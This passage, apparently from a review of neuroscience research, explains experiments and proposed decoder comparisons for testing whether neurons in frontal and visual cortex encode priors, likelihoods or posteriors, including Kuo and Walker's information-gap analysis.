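A purely mechanical explanation is also possible. Variability falls in many parts of the cortex after a stimulus appears, and strong input might stabilize a network whether or not its activity represents uncertainty. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change uncertainty while keeping the strength of the input fixed, then test whether variability still changes with uncertainty.

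### A learned prior that bends neural activity

Hansem Sohn, Mehrdad Jazayeri and colleagues studied the effect of a prior more directly in 2019. Two monkeys did a version of the time-reproduction task described earlier, with intervals drawn from either 480–800 ms or 800–1,200 ms. A coloured cue indicated which range to expect. Like people, the monkeys shifted their responses towards the middle of the current range.

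The researchers recorded from the dorsomedial frontal cortex, which is involved in timing movements. They described the activity of all the recorded neurons at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so changes in activity trace a path. The path curved during the period when the second flash might appear. The position on the path when the flash came predicted how fast the later activity would unfold, and therefore when the monkey would respond.

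A curved path can produce the bias that a prior requires. For example, activity might move at a constant speed along a third of a circle between 480 and 800 ms, while later processing uses only its position along the straight line joining the two ends. The path runs parallel to the line in the middle but at an angle to it near the ends, so activity advances more slowly along the line near the ends. If later processing converts distance to time at the rate that is correct for the middle, it will treat 480 ms as 508 ms and 800 ms as 772 ms, but the intermediate intervals of 560 and 720 ms will hardly change.

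This is a plausible mechanism for near-optimal estimates, and because the path is linked to the later response, it is more than a pattern found by a decoder. But the mechanism does not require any group of neurons to represent the prior, multiply it by a likelihood and pass on a posterior. Months of practice with feedback could have shaped the path into the kind of direct conversion that Jazayeri and Shadlen suggested. Anticipation may also contribute to the curve, because the longer the flash is delayed, the more likely it is to appear in the next moment.

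### Decoding a quantity and using it

A decoder can extract information that the brain never uses. If a researcher varies only contrast, for example, a decoder can predict the ideal observer's uncertainty from the brightness of a few pixels in a video of the screen, even though the screen doesn't represent uncertainty. A powerful decoder applied to neurons can also perform the inference itself, so the probability distribution it outputs may have been computed by the decoder rather than the brain.

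The experiments above address this problem to different degrees. Walker's group found that the decoded width predicted choices when the stimulus stayed the same, and van Bergen and Jehee related it to how much people relied on earlier evidence. These relationships make it more likely that the brain uses information correlated with the width. They do not establish that later areas get this information from the recorded neurons, since the activity of those neurons could fluctuate together with that of other neurons that affect the decision. The mixed results of stimulating and silencing MSTd in the heading experiments are a reason for caution.

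To test directly whether the brain uses the width of the likelihood, an experimenter could try to stimulate or suppress V1 neurons during the categorization task so that the decoded likelihood became wider but stayed centred at 7.5°. The monkey should then choose the narrow category more often if its brain uses the width, but should show no such systematic shift if its brain uses only the best estimate. The experiment would be difficult because most changes in activity would also move the estimate or make the image look different.

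The brain could use uncertainty without representing it at every stage. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel distinguish between a brain that works out uncertainty only for the decision at hand and a fully Bayesian one that represents it throughout perception. In the first, visual areas might pass on a best estimate of tilt and signs of image quality, such as contrast, and a decision area could learn from feedback how far to move the boundary. In the second, visual areas would represent uncertainty about many features and how they depend on each other, even when the current task didn't require it.

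Koblinger and colleagues think the neural evidence supports a fully Bayesian brain but the behavioural evidence is insufficient. In most experiments, observers make one judgement about one feature, which they can do well without representing how features depend on each other. To test whether people represent these dependencies, an experimenter could show them an ambiguous image, then tell them which feature to report, and then reveal the value of a related feature. If they had represented how the two features depend on each other, they should adjust their answer by the right amount without further practice.

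### Why the prior has to change

The sampling evidence suggests that V1 represents a posterior, whereas Walker's group decoded a likelihood. These results cannot show which one V1 represents, because the posterior and likelihood are almost interchangeable when the prior is fixed. If right-leaning tilts are always four times as common as left-leaning ones, dividing the posterior odds of a right-leaning tilt by four gives the likelihood ratio, and a flexible decoder can learn to make this conversion.

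Kuo and Walker therefore propose an experiment that uses two situations with different priors and applies two decoders to the same neural activity. A likelihood decoder produces a likelihood, which the researcher then multiplies by the correct prior for the situation. A posterior decoder has to produce the posterior from the activity alone. The decoder that matches the neural code should perform better.

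They measure how well a design separates the codes by the "information gap", the average penalty for using the wrong decoder when both decoders are as good as possible. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct posterior and the one the wrong decoder produces. In an example with only two possible tilts, right is four times as common as left in situation A, and the ratio is reversed in situation B.

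| | Neurons encode the likelihood | Neurons encode the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decoder | Posterior decoder | Likelihood decoder |
| Trials that produce identical activity | The image fits both tilts equally well, in A or B | The image favours left by four to one in A, or right by four to one in B |
| Correct probability of right | 80% in A, 20% in B | 50% in both |
| Probability from the wrong decoder | 50% in both | 80% in A, 20% in B |
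| Penalty on these trials | 0.28 bits | 0.32 bits |

In both columns, the decoder fails because it would have to give two different answers for the same activity. With a likelihood code, this can happen for any image, since the activity carries no information about the situation. With a posterior code, it happens only when two different measurements lead to the same posterior in the two situations. The information gap for a posterior code is therefore often much smaller, by up to a factor of ten in Kuo and Walker's simulations. A posterior code is harder to identify, so they suggest choosing the priors mainly to make that easier.

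This reasoning leads to the priors given earlier for faint images. Clearer images need priors that are closer together and narrower. Priors with many extreme values would be a poor choice, because measurements from the two situations would rarely lead to the same posterior. In simulations, the difference between trained decoders approached the calculated gap as Kuo and Walker added neurons and trials. They used as many as 30,000 trials, so an experiment would need a large dataset as well as suitable priors.

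To show the problem with existing data, Kuo and Walker applied both decoders to 169 recording sessions from the Allen Institute's survey of the mouse visual system. All orientations were equally common in these sessions, so the information gap was zero. As expected, the decoders performed almost identically, differing by 0.0024 on average (standard deviation 0.064, p = 0.63). Both codes predict this result, so it isn't evidence for or against either. The macaque recordings by Walker's group have the same limitation.

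Some experiments have changed the prior, but for other purposes. Sohn's group did so while recording from frontal cortex, where even supporters of likelihood coding in V1 would expect a prior to have an effect. The brain-wide recordings from mice showed weak signals of a changing prior in V1 before the stimulus appeared, but this does not establish that V1 combined the prior with the visual evidence. Kuo and Walker say that a targeted comparison of the two codes has yet to be done.

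Such an experiment would need to rule out adaptation. Neurons often respond less to a repeated stimulus, so a new distribution of tilts could change V1 activity even if V1 encoded only likelihoods. But adaptation and a prior should often have opposite effects, because repeated exposure to one tilt tends to push the apparent tilt of similar patterns away from it, whereas a prior centred on that tilt should pull estimates towards it. Switching between situations at random from trial to trial, with a cue before each image, would also give adaptation less time to build up separately in each.

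Animals may not learn the priors exactly either, so Kuo and Walker suggest estimating each animal's prior from its choices and using it to recalculate the information gap. They also allow for intermediate codes, in which the prior affects early visual activity, but less than it would in a full posterior code. In the earlier example, a posterior code predicts estimates 15° apart in the two situations. A reliable difference of 5° would favour an intermediate code if the animal's own prior was as strong as the one in the experiment.
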